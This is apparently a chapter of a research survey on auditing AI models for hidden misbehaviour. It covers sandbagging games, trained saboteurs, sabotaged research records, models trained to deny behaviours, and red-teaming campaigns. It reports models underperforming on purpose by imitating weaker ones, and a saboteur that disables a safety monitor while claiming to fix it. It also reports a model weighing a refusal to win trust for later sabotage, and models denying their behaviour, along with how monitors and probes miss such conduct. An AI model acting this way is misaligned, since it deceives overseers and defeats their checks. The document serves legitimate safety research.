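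After the trial, the auditors learned the truth about all five models, feedback of a kind that had helped people in several of the experiments described earlier. But the red team had also learned from the trial. In the final, both sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, and two of the harmless models behaved oddly. Odd behaviour, which had been the auditors' best clue in the trial, now led them to suspect harmless models.

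### What the verdicts were worth

In phase one, the auditors put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models. They put it at 25% for Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They flagged the other sandbagger and all three harmless models.

Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The red team had trained Oak to sandbag on the hacking puzzles but not on general reasoning, yet the auditors suspected it most on general reasoning (92%) and less on the puzzles (75%). Across all the models, they put the probability of sandbagging at 75% or more for seven combinations of model and test, and were right only about Oak on the hacking puzzles.

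Once they could train the models, they got two of the five right, up from one. They corrected two verdicts by raising Cedar to 96% and lowering Maple to 49%, but they also lowered Oak to 49%, which made a correct verdict wrong. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to show that the methods were worse than guessing, since coin tosses would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

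The auditors reached no firm conclusion about Maple or Oak. Their final estimate for both was 49%, which counted as a correct verdict on Maple and a wrong one on Oak. An auditor who reported 49% for all five models without examining them would have scored three out of five, better than the real auditors did in either phase.

The thresholds also gave the auditors a reason to misstate their beliefs. A credence between 50% and 90% could never count as right, so an auditor who thought a model was 60% likely to be sandbagging did best by reporting 90%. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated for this reason. Nine of the ten overall credences in the final were either 49% or between 91% and 96%. Those above 90% may therefore mean only that the auditors thought sandbagging was more likely than not.

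Scoring the credences directly avoids the thresholds. If a sandbagger counts as 1 and a harmless model as 0, the average squared gap between credence and truth was 0.08 in the trial, 0.63 in phase one and 0.45 in phase two. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25. This measure penalises overconfidence heavily, so it may make the auditors look worse than they were, but it shows that training access helped them more than one extra correct verdict suggests.

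The auditors' credences also show that they had become more suspicious. In the trial the credences added up to 200%, which amounts to expecting two sandbaggers, the true number. In phase one they added up to 396%, or nearly four sandbaggers out of five models. Exaggeration probably explains part of the rise, but the rules had rewarded exaggeration in the trial too.

### Why reading and prompting failed

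The auditors searched the transcripts for mistakes that a capable model would be unlikely to make by accident, but found none in Cedar's. One question was how many musical instruments were in a list that included a couch, four chairs and five trombones. When the researchers supplied the secret cue, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the five trombones as one instrument, included the chairs in its total after noting that they weren't instruments, and answered 8. The weak model that Cedar had learned to imitate answered 6. Both wrong answers look like ordinary carelessness. In the earlier formula, the share of failures the auditors could recognise was close to zero, so reading more transcripts would hardly have helped.

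People might have caught cruder attempts. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* expressed confidence that humans would notice the sandbagging seen in models at the time. The Cedar result is consistent with this, because Cedar had special training in imitation, whereas Anthropic had only prompted its models to sandbag.

Some behaviour in harmless models looked suspicious to the auditors. An automated auditor observed that Baobab had got 49.9% of its science answers right, and suggested that it might be aiming for a score that would look neither weak nor strong. The human auditors were suspicious of Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors treated the same behaviour as normal in the reference model but suspicious in Yew, because they expected more from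 a model of Yew's apparent size.

Reading the transcripts did uncover one fault that nobody had planted. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, Maple played a melodramatic character called Stein, who threatened to break out of a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down his captor. The red team hadn't known about this, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong to call Maple harmless. A person reading 300 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 9% chance of finding Stein, so it was worth searching all of them automatically, even though the search missed Cedar.

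The auditors based most of their phase-one verdicts on prompting. They added 16 texts to the models' instructions, including psalms, pep talks and orders to do badly. They reasoned that a psalm shouldn't make an honest model better at science, so an improvement would suggest a hidden ability. But irrelevant texts raised the scores of harmless models too, and Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model did.

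The design of a tic-tac-toe test produced one misleading improvement. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could win by copying an example game. After the auditors showed Maple a transcript of a winning game, its success rate rose from 5% to 48%, which they took as strong evidence of sandbagging. The reference model already won or drew 97% of its games, so the auditors couldn't use it to see how much an honest model might gain.

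Chance probably misled the auditors as well. They didn't have time to repeat the tests often enough to distinguish small gains from ordinary variation, and trying 16 texts on several tests gave them many opportunities to see a gain that was only luck. They suspected Oak on the hacking puzzles because of a gain of only eight points.

Asking the models whether they were being deceptive didn't help the auditors either, since the sandbaggers in the trial said yes no more often than the harmless models. When questioned, Oak insisted that it was trying its hardest. This could have been a lie, but Oak may instead have learned to answer badly in certain conditions without representing itself as holding back, which would put it with the opossum in the ranking of animal deception described earlier.

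*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a test that psychologists use to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory or other abilities. Someone who knows nothing gets about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose option E or F 58% of the time.

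A strong preference for certain answer positions could be a clue, but a model that imitates a weaker one well should also imitate the weaker model's position preferences. Cedar would also have passed the psychologists' test, since it scored 37% on the science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Evidence that the auditors didn't trust

In phase one, the auditors also used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The auditors trained each probe on activations recorded while the model played an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then looked for the dishonest pattern in the activations from the tests.

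Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers confirmed that these scores generally fell when they gave Cedar its secret cue, and that the difference remained after they controlled for whether its answers were right. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

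The auditors had several reasons not to rely on the probes. Double negatives and repeated answer options raised their scores, as the red team had hoped, and the auditors found no clean way to correct for this. Oak's probe failed a basic check because its scores didn't rise when the auditors told Oak to do badly, so they rightly ignored it. Maple's scores looked high compared with those from a few ordinary conversations, such as a question about the capital of France, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set. The auditors also couldn't be sure that any of the probes had learned to recognise dishonesty rather than something that merely accompanied it in the training examples.

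If the auditors had accused only the model with consistently high scores, they would have been right about four of the five models and missed only Oak, though that rule is easy to choose in hindsight. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. The auditors' caution about probes was reasonable, but they applied it unevenly, because they based most of their verdicts on prompting, which had no better record of separating sandbaggers from harmless models.

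### Restoring an ability with one correct answer

In phase two, the auditors looked for a question that a suspect consistently got wrong and a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, consistently got right. They trained the suspect repeatedly on that single correct answer, then tested the suspect again. They expected one example to unlock an ability the model was hiding, but to teach an honest model very little.

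The results below include tests that the researchers ran after the game, among them all the training on hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

| Model and test | Before training | After one demonstration | With the secret cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Cedar, hacking puzzles | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak, hacking puzzles | 28% | 64% | 41% |
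| Baobab, science | 55% | 65% | no cue |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | no cue |
| Reference model, general reasoning | 61% | 71% | no cue |

One demonstration raised both sandbaggers' scores to at least the level they reached with the cue on every test where they had been underperforming by 10 points or more. But it also raised the scores of honest models. Without the tic-tac-toe result, which is again largely due to the predictable opponent, a cut-off of 15 points would separate the sandbaggers from the honest models in this table, but the auditors could not have known in advance where to put it. They also kept the best-scoring stage of training, which tends to make every model's gain look larger.

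Drawing out a hidden ability is therefore easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to measure its full ability, whatever the reason for the low first score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend investigating this kind of training for use before tests of dangerous abilities. An auditor who has to decide whether the model was sandbagging must also rule out innocent explanations for the improved score. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

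Baobab shows how hard it can be to rule out innocent explanations. The auditors correctly noticed that it could do better at science than its first score suggested, but they mistook this for sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom concede in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, their informal commentary on the game, that the secret-cue models were not structurally different from honest models that nobody had prompted or trained well, since both do better under some conditions than others. They suggest that the red team should either have trained the harmless models to full ability first, or have made sandbaggers that represented themselves as underperforming on purpose.

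The training method also has limits as a remedy. It worked on Oak only when the demonstration came from the hacking puzzles. Training Oak on reasoning or programming, where it wasn't sandbagging, left its hacking score unchanged. By contrast, a single science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. An open-ended research task may have no correct answer to demonstrate. A model with its own reasons to sandbag might also perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform elsewhere. Experiments on models with a planted cue can't test this, and those models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

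After the game, the researchers added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever held them back. Scores sometimes rose, with the largest gains where a model performed furthest below the model it came from. The same pattern appeared when the secret cue had already unlocked the model's abilities, so the method detected underperformance in general and couldn't identify its cause.

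### More time or more access

Several mistakes came from a lack of time. The auditors never trained Yew, and never trained any model on the hacking puzzles. Taylor and colleagues estimate that if the auditors had done both, they would probably have become less suspicious of Yew and caught Oak. With Cedar and Maple, that would have made four correct verdicts out of five. More repetitions would also have shown that some of the gains from prompting were due to chance, and a larger set of ordinary conversations would have removed the misleading probe result for Maple.

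This estimate is optimistic because the researchers knew which models were sandbaggers when they ran the extra experiments. Taylor and Bloom add that other methods had already misled the auditors by the time they began training the models. More time for prompting could have misled them further, since each new text gave a harmless model another chance to improve.

The auditors spent 160 hours without finding suspicious behaviour in Cedar's replies, and the evidence that eventually exposed it came from training. The only earlier sign came from probes, which also need access to a model's internal workings. The AI Security Institute says outside evaluators often lack this access. With only Cedar's replies to go on, they would probably have cleared it too.

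Classifying Baobab correctly might have required comparing it with the model it came from, which few auditors could do. In the later analysis, prompting helped to identify sandbaggers when the researchers made this comparison, because a sandbagger generally improved more than its original. The rules of the game forbade it. In a real audit, a developer might have earlier versions of a model, but probably not one that is equally able and known to be honest.

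The audit can't establish a detection rate because only one team of auditors took part, and they couldn't repeat the game after learning the answers. Another team might have trusted the probes or started training with the hacking puzzles. All four sandbaggers in the two games came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some team members also briefly misunderstood the rules, thinking that a model couldn't count as harmless if the auditors could raise its score by more than 10 points through prompting.

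For the reasons given earlier, a model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might be easier or harder to catch than the red team's sandbaggers. The red team prepared a model closer to this case, Willow, but it wasn't ready in time for the game. Willow had learned from instructions to do badly and was then trained further to remove the obvious signs. The auditors never systematically questioned the models about transcripts the models had just produced. Taylor and Bloom expect such questioning to work better on a model that represents itself as sandbagging than it would have on Cedar or Oak.

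## Blind audits of models trained to sabotage or to conceal a behaviour

Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar in the sandbagging game because its mistakes looked ordinary. Anthropic ran an easier test, in which the saboteurs left plain evidence, though only in some of a few thousand transcripts. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human auditor distinguished three saboteurs from two benign models within two hours. The automated auditor that had produced the transcripts identified only one of the three from its own summary and scores alone.

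### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents, so a model trying to harm the company would have many opportunities. Researchers tested whether the audit Anthropic runs on new models before release would catch such a model. They took an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's code and trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The researchers call these models overt saboteurs because they did not train them to evade an audit.

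An automated auditor called Petri did the questioning, using the same settings as in a real audit. It turned about 700 starting instructions into about 2,100 transcripts, scored each for several kinds of concerning behaviour, and wrote a report. Sam Bowman, one of the paper's authors, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read the reports and chose transcripts to examine. Reading every transcript in two hours would have left him at most 3.4 seconds for each.

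Bowman put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time. Bowman wasn't guessing, because he found several clear examples of sabotage by each saboteur, but one auditor and five models are too few to establish a detection rate.

In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the functions that supply the monitor's warning patterns return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the service. Anyone who compared the report with the edits could see that the monitor no longer detected anything.

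In another transcript, an employee ordered the model, without authority, to release another AI system outside the company. The model refused, which would have counted in its favour if Bowman had looked only at its actions. Before refusing, however, it mentioned in its written reasoning a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. The weak store in Kreps and Wilson's model fights early competitors for much the same reason.

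The benign models also gave some cause for suspicion. One of them, while acting as a monitor, wrote a report that was clearly false and misleading. Bowman looked for further clear examples of sabotage but found none, so his credence stayed below 50%.

### How summaries and averages lost the evidence

Petri's summary report gave clear examples of sabotage for only one saboteur, the most destructive. The other two were trained on mostly subtle examples. Petri nearly always flagged their sabotage in the individual transcript's summary and scores but left it out of the summary report, and their average scores were no worse than the benign models'.

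An example with invented figures shows how an average can hide this much. Suppose Petri scores 2,000 transcripts from each model on a scale of 1 to 10, and ordinary transcripts average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If a saboteur reveals its sabotage in 20 transcripts, and those score 10 instead of 3, its average rises by 0.07. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two identical models. But if someone sorts the transcripts by score, those 20 will be at or near the top, and a person can read them in an hour or so.

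Bowman found most of his evidence this way. He did well to look beyond the obvious categories, since many incriminating transcripts scored high on "unprompted bizarre behaviour".

The averages failed partly because the benign models were unusually erratic. All five models behaved worse than the released version of Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues say auditors could have identified every saboteur from the scores alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version. So a person was needed when the comparison models were erratic, but a new model in a real audit may or may not be erratic.

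Bowman did not conduct any of the rounds himself, so his success is evidence that an experienced person can find and interpret the right records, but it does not show how well he would have questioned the models. It also depended on saboteurs that misbehaved openly, including in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The audit would be much harder if a model's sabotage looked like honest mistakes. An auditor might then have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do effectively.

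### Sabotage that resembles an honest mistake

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested people on this harder case. A human expert stood in for a misaligned AI. The expert answered ten new research questions honestly, then returned to nine of them and tried to reach a misleading conclusion without getting caught, which produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Earlier tests, including Redwood's own benchmark of sabotaged machine-learning code, had used published projects, whose true results an AI auditor might have learned in training.

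Twenty-five auditors, whose experience of machine learning varied widely, carried out 104 audits. Each audit consisted of 90 minutes of active work on a single record, which included the final report, the code, the results, and a log of commands and file changes. In most audits, the auditor also received two reports on the record by Claude Opus 4.8. Auditors could consult other AI agents and rerun experiments with no limit on computing costs. The researchers told the auditors that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged, and after each audit they revealed whether it had been and, if so, how.

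These auditors had logs, tools, a known base rate and prompt feedback, a combination almost nobody in the earlier experiments had. Yet their median credence in sabotage was 54% for the sabotaged records and 40% for the honest ones. In a random pairing of one audit of each kind, the sabotaged record has the higher credence 59% of the time, counting ties as half. This is an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. The equivalent d′ is about 0.32, not far above the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging strangers.

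If a credence of 50% or more counts as a flag, the auditors flagged 55% of the sabotaged records and 35% of the honest ones. In the game, 64% of their flags were correct. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of records were sabotaged and both rates stayed the same, 1.6% of flags would be correct. Lowering the threshold to 30% catches 82% of the sabotaged records but also flags 73% of the honest ones.

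### Why the records helped so little

A log helps most when it contradicts a report, as the record of edits did when the saboteur claimed to have repaired the monitor. But a researcher can choose an unsuitable experiment, run it as described and report the result accurately. The log then matches the report, and auditors must judge whether the poor choice was deliberate. Honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and doubtful choices, and Redwood's auditors couldn't question the researcher about them.

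In one sabotaged record, an auditor identified the main flaw exactly but still put the probability of sabotage below 50%. This may have been reasonable, because an honest researcher could have made the same choice. An auditor can therefore repair the research without recognising the sabotage. Finding the flaw may be enough if the aim is a reliable result, but a company deciding whether to keep using a model also needs to know why the flaw is there.

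A surprising conclusion is also not a reliable sign of sabotage, because honest experiments often produced surprising results. The saboteur and other Redwood researchers predicted the results of six of the honest experiments beforehand, and only about 40% of their predictions, weighted by importance, were fully correct. The auditors' suspicion of a report was also almost unrelated to how much the sabotage had changed its conclusions (a correlation of 0.10).

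The auditors missed most of the flaws. The saboteur had planted 33, and auditors had 155 opportunities to find one across all the audits. They fully identified the flaw in 17% of these cases, partly identified it in 9% and missed it in the rest. In 22 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor did not even partly identify any of the planted flaws.

Auditors who found a prominent flaw still missed others. One record had three major flaws, each of which had to be corrected to avoid a seriously distorted conclusion. Four of its five auditors fully identified the same flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but nobody found the other two. The flaw they found was easy to spot because the saboteur made the mistake of running a late test whose result pointed straight to it.

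Extra time helped only a little, if at all. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.59 at the end, a rise that could be due to chance. Some auditors also abandoned correct answers. After 30 minutes, the auditors had fully identified 22 flaws, but their final reports fully identified only 13 of those.

Practice with feedback didn't clearly improve the auditors' performance either, even though one person had produced all the sabotage and they could have learned that person's habits. Many auditors completed only a few audits and the records differed in difficulty, so some learning may have gone undetected. The feedback was also harder to use than in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people only needed to learn how often an adviser was right. Learning what was wrong with one research project may not help much in auditing the next.

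How these results carry over to an AI saboteur is uncertain. Redwood's expert knew the honest result in advance and had unlimited time to think, advantages that a model facing a new question might lack. But the rules required the expert to sabotage every project they attempted, while a model could wait for an easy opportunity. The expert had rated how easy each attack would be to detect. No human or AI auditor found any flaw in the two rated hardest, though the auditors were no less suspicious of those records than of the others.

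### How AI auditors did on the same records

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the records to AI auditors, which couldn't run experiments and received no feedback. The table below shows the average share of planted flaws that auditors identified, with half credit for a partial diagnosis.

| Auditor | Major flaws, one report | Major flaws, best of two reports | Minor flaws, one report |
|---|---|---|---|
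| People with AI help | 25% | 38% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the reports given to people) | 28% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 47% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 56% | 30% |

In their final reports, auditors identified slightly fewer flaws than Opus had in the reports they started from. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that 90 minutes of human work improved the reports. When auditors described which tools had been useful, they mentioned the supplied reports in only 21 of 93 audits. They may have dismissed correct suggestions along with wrong ones.

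The strongest models also separated sabotaged from honest records better than the human auditors did, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Astra and 0.73 for Fable 5.1. But ten research questions are too few to rule out that people are just as good. The researchers had developed the AI auditors' instructions on four of the ten projects, but the models kept their lead on the other six. Astra and Fable 5.1 were newer than any model the human auditors could use, so the comparison may understate what people could do with help from current models.

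### Models trained not to confess

Redwood's auditors might have learned more if they could have questioned the saboteur. The AuditBench experiments indicate that questioning reveals much less once a model has learned to deny its behaviour. The 56 models had learned their hidden behaviours from either conversations or documents, then received either weaker or stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models taught by conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those taught by documents to about 51%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

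Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the auditor. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. When it could only hold conversations and set the target's instructions, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Auditors could detect behaviours that appear in most replies, such as self-promotion, by talking to the model, but conversation worked badly for those that appear only in a particular setting. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would not see the behaviour.

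The auditor could expose this model by making it write the user's side of a conversation. Training against confession had changed how the model replied as an assistant, but the users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, compared the reply with those given to people from other companies, and saw the favouritism. On the models with the weaker training against confession, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had a tool that generated many such conversations automatically, but rarely found it through conversation alone.

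The best tool overall had the target continue many pieces of raw text, with no conversation, and raised the success rate to 58%. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The auditor succeeded on these models more than 80% of the time, which implies an average of about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

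Later work shows the same divide. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that one method, which analyses what fine-tuning changed in a model, does much better than earlier techniques on the document-trained models but hardly improves on the baseline for the others. In April 2026, Anthropic announced introspection adapters, an approach that trains a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. Both approaches target only behaviours that came from fine-tuning.

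When the researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, they also found a fault that nobody had planted. Some models kept writing past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. The researchers traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and ran all the experiments again. The success rates given here are the corrected ones. As with Maple's outburst as Stein, the people who made the models had missed the problem, and an automatic search of every transcript found it.

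### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what each tool revealed without an auditor. Some tools that produced clear clues in this check did little to raise the auditor's success rate, often because the auditor didn't use them. One tool let the auditor have the target continue raw text. In two thirds of the runs where this tool was available, the auditor never used it, and it helped only when another model wrote the texts and ran them in bulk.

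Other tools misled the auditor. One altered the target's internal activations to make it more honest, and the success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time on these false confessions. An interrogator who pressed a model hard enough might also get false confessions, and in a real audit nobody could check them against a list of planted behaviours.

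The auditor also did worse, at 30.9%, when it could read summaries of the 50 most concerning transcripts from Petri. Bowman's success had depended on a similar shortlist. In AuditBench, however, Petri worked from 106 standard instructions, largely about opportunities for serious sabotage, and most of the planted behaviours were unrelated to it. The auditor followed up the wrong suspicions and questioned the target about a third as often as it did without the summaries. It recognised a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

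The auditor sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. It is much easier to recognise that a clue fits a given explanation than to think of the explanation. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). Another model wrote programs that passed only the specific tests it had been shown. A tool for inspecting its activations pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

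It is unclear how much of this applies to people. A person might try a neglected tool or think of a better explanation, but a more capable AI probably would too. In Redwood's study, the nine AI auditors' scores for identifying flaws had a correlation of 0.84 with their general ability. Like the AuditBench agent, however, Redwood's human auditors abandoned correct diagnoses and got little from the reports they were given.

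AuditBench also can't measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest model, because all its models have a hidden behaviour. A run could count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. If an auditor reported ten suspicions about an ordinary model, somebody would have to investigate each one.

### Dividing the work between people and AI auditors

One reason to use AI auditors in these experiments is that people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent, which succeeded 13% of the time when working alone, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined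 their findings. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many transcripts that might be concerning, and a person had to review them. The same division of work succeeded in the audit of the overt saboteurs, where the machine searched widely and a person decided which of the problems it flagged were real. This works when a fault is obvious to anyone who reads the right transcript.

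Redwood's records had no such page, and there the people were weakest at the job this arrangement gives them. Different auditors often found different flaws, so their combined reports covered much more than any single report. Together, the reports of three people who each worked for 30 minutes covered 39% of the major flaws, while one person's report after 90 minutes covered 25%. A team with limited time might therefore do better with several short, independent reviews by different people than with one long review.

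That comparison assumes that someone can identify the correct diagnoses among those submitted. Three auditors could submit up to 15 guesses between them, and auditors' confidence was a poor guide to which were right, with a median of 30% for correct guesses and 20% for the rest. A team could test the most plausible guesses by correcting the suspected flaw, rerunning the experiment and seeing whether the conclusion changed. This would show which flaws affected the result, but not which were deliberate.

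Adding a human report to one from a strong AI auditor did not reliably help. One human report and one Fable 5.1 report together covered 52% of the major flaws, compared with 56% for two Fable reports. People fully identified one flaw that no AI auditor noticed, and AI auditors fully identified several that no person noticed. All the reports combined failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that giving AI auditors more of the work also creates a problem because the auditor may itself be untrustworthy. An AI auditor that deliberately ignored sabotage would look much like one that had failed to find it. People could check for this by adding records with known flaws to the real ones and counting how many the auditor reports, provided the auditor can't tell which records they planted.

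## Red-teaming campaigns and questioning a model about what it did

Auditors in a blind game know that the model may be hiding something. People in a red-teaming campaign usually have the simpler job of making a model produce output that its developer forbids. A campaign can involve hundreds of testers and thousands of conversations, but the usual score doesn't measure how well testers detect deception.

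### How a campaign runs

In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argue that red teaming needs a well-defined goal, clear roles, incentives, coordination and standardised reports. In 2025 they ran two online experiments that work like small campaigns. Walter (2026) describes the experiments in detail in his dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*.

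The testers were 1,075 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, who had all agreed to see potentially harmful content. The instructions explained the scoring and bonuses, and testers had to answer five comprehension questions before starting. Each tester then held three conversations with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. They could use any approach, and sent eight to ten messages per conversation on average. After each reply, an automatic classifier from OpenAI scored how harassing the text was, from 0 to 1, and the tester saw the score immediately. Testers received a fixed payment plus a bonus based on the best reply in each conversation. The median tester took about 35 minutes.

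Other campaigns have people review the findings. In a contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, entrants submitted reports of flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A panel of judges evaluated the reports, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Human reviewers can catch a classifier's mistakes, and they give testers a reason to document a flaw well enough for someone who wasn't in the conversation to check it.

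### What the usual score measures

Red-teaming campaigns usually measure the share of attempts that produce forbidden output. This works for content that testers can recognise on sight, but a successful lie looks like an honest answer, so testers count the conversation as good behaviour.

A campaign that counted only the deceptions its testers noticed could rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model deceives testers in 10% of conversations and they notice one deception in 20, while another deceives them in 2% of conversations and they notice half. The testers will report deception in 0.5% of conversations with the first model and 1% with the second, so the first will seem to deceive them half as often when it actually does so five times as often.

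More testers would make these percentages more precise but would not correct them. To measure deception, a campaign's organisers would have to ask testers after each conversation what they believed the model had done, then compare their answers with a record of what it did. They would also have to do this for conversations in which the model had reported its actions honestly.

### Paying testers to spread out

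Testers working at the same time tend to try the same obvious approaches. The Karlsruhe experiments tested whether bonuses could prevent this. One group earned bonuses only for harassing output. The other group's bonuses depended on the harassment score multiplied by a novelty score, which measured how much a reply differed in meaning from the most similar reply anyone in the group had already obtained. Testers in this group would therefore earn little for reproducing someone else's discovery.

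The results below are averages for the reply in each conversation that had the highest combined score.

| | Paid for harassment | Paid for harassment and novelty |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| First experiment: novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| First experiment: combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Second experiment: harassment | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Second experiment: novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 |
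| Second experiment: combined score | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Paying testers for novelty made them less successful at obtaining harassing output and hardly changed the average novelty. Walter concludes that the incentive backfired. The evidence is stronger for the fall in harassment (p = 0.005 and p = 0.016 in two-sided tests) than for the fall in the combined score (p = 0.050 and p = 0.074).

Lower pay is an unlikely explanation. In the first experiment, the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so it could only reduce a tester's bonus. In the second, the researchers rescaled it to run from 1 to 2, so it could only increase the bonus, but testers still obtained less harassing output. They also sent nearly as many messages as the other group in that experiment, so they don't seem to have tried less hard. They may have found it difficult to pursue two aims at once.

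The novelty bonus may have worked better for testers who elicited harassing replies. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was 0.425 with the bonus and 0.406 without it in the first experiment, and 0.419 and 0.403 in the second. But this comparison leaves out failed attempts, and because the bonus also affected who succeeded, the successful testers in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

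Better methods would have helped most testers more than new incentives. They often wrote hateful or insulting messages, apparently expecting the model to respond the same way, although less direct approaches worked better. The higher-earning half of the testers produced nearly all the combined score. This is partly because earnings depended on the scores, but Walter reasonably recommends selecting and training testers, and requiring a minimum level of harm before paying for novelty.

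Such a bonus would be harder to design for finding deception. Testers paid for every lie they report have a reason to report doubtful ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate. If they are paid only for confirmed lies, they have a reason to concentrate on claims that are easy to check. Novelty pay could still get testers to try different scenarios instead of rewording the same one.

### A public contest that asked for deception

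In August 2025, OpenAI invited the public to find faults in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. The contest rules, set out in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), list deception, sandbagging, hidden motivations, sabotage and evaluation awareness among the topics of interest. Infosecurity Magazine described the same topics at the launch, from lying to exploiting flaws in a model's reward signal.

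Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five findings, each with the prompts, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce the result. They could examine the model's internal workings but not retrain it. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Ten winners would receive $50,000 each.

The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. Under these rules, proving a finding mainly meant reproducing the behaviour. A fully scripted run that gave the same result every time earned 5 for reproducibility, and a program that automatically demonstrated the fault across variations earned 10.

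That standard rules out flukes, but it doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a lie. The rules defined deception as "knowingly" stating falsehoods to achieve a goal, yet none of the five scales measured whether the model had the right information or what the falsehood achieved. The judges may have considered this anyway, since several study deception. Entrants who tried for the full 10 could also have chosen variations that changed what the model had reason to believe, which would have been closer to the test Smith and colleagues recommend.

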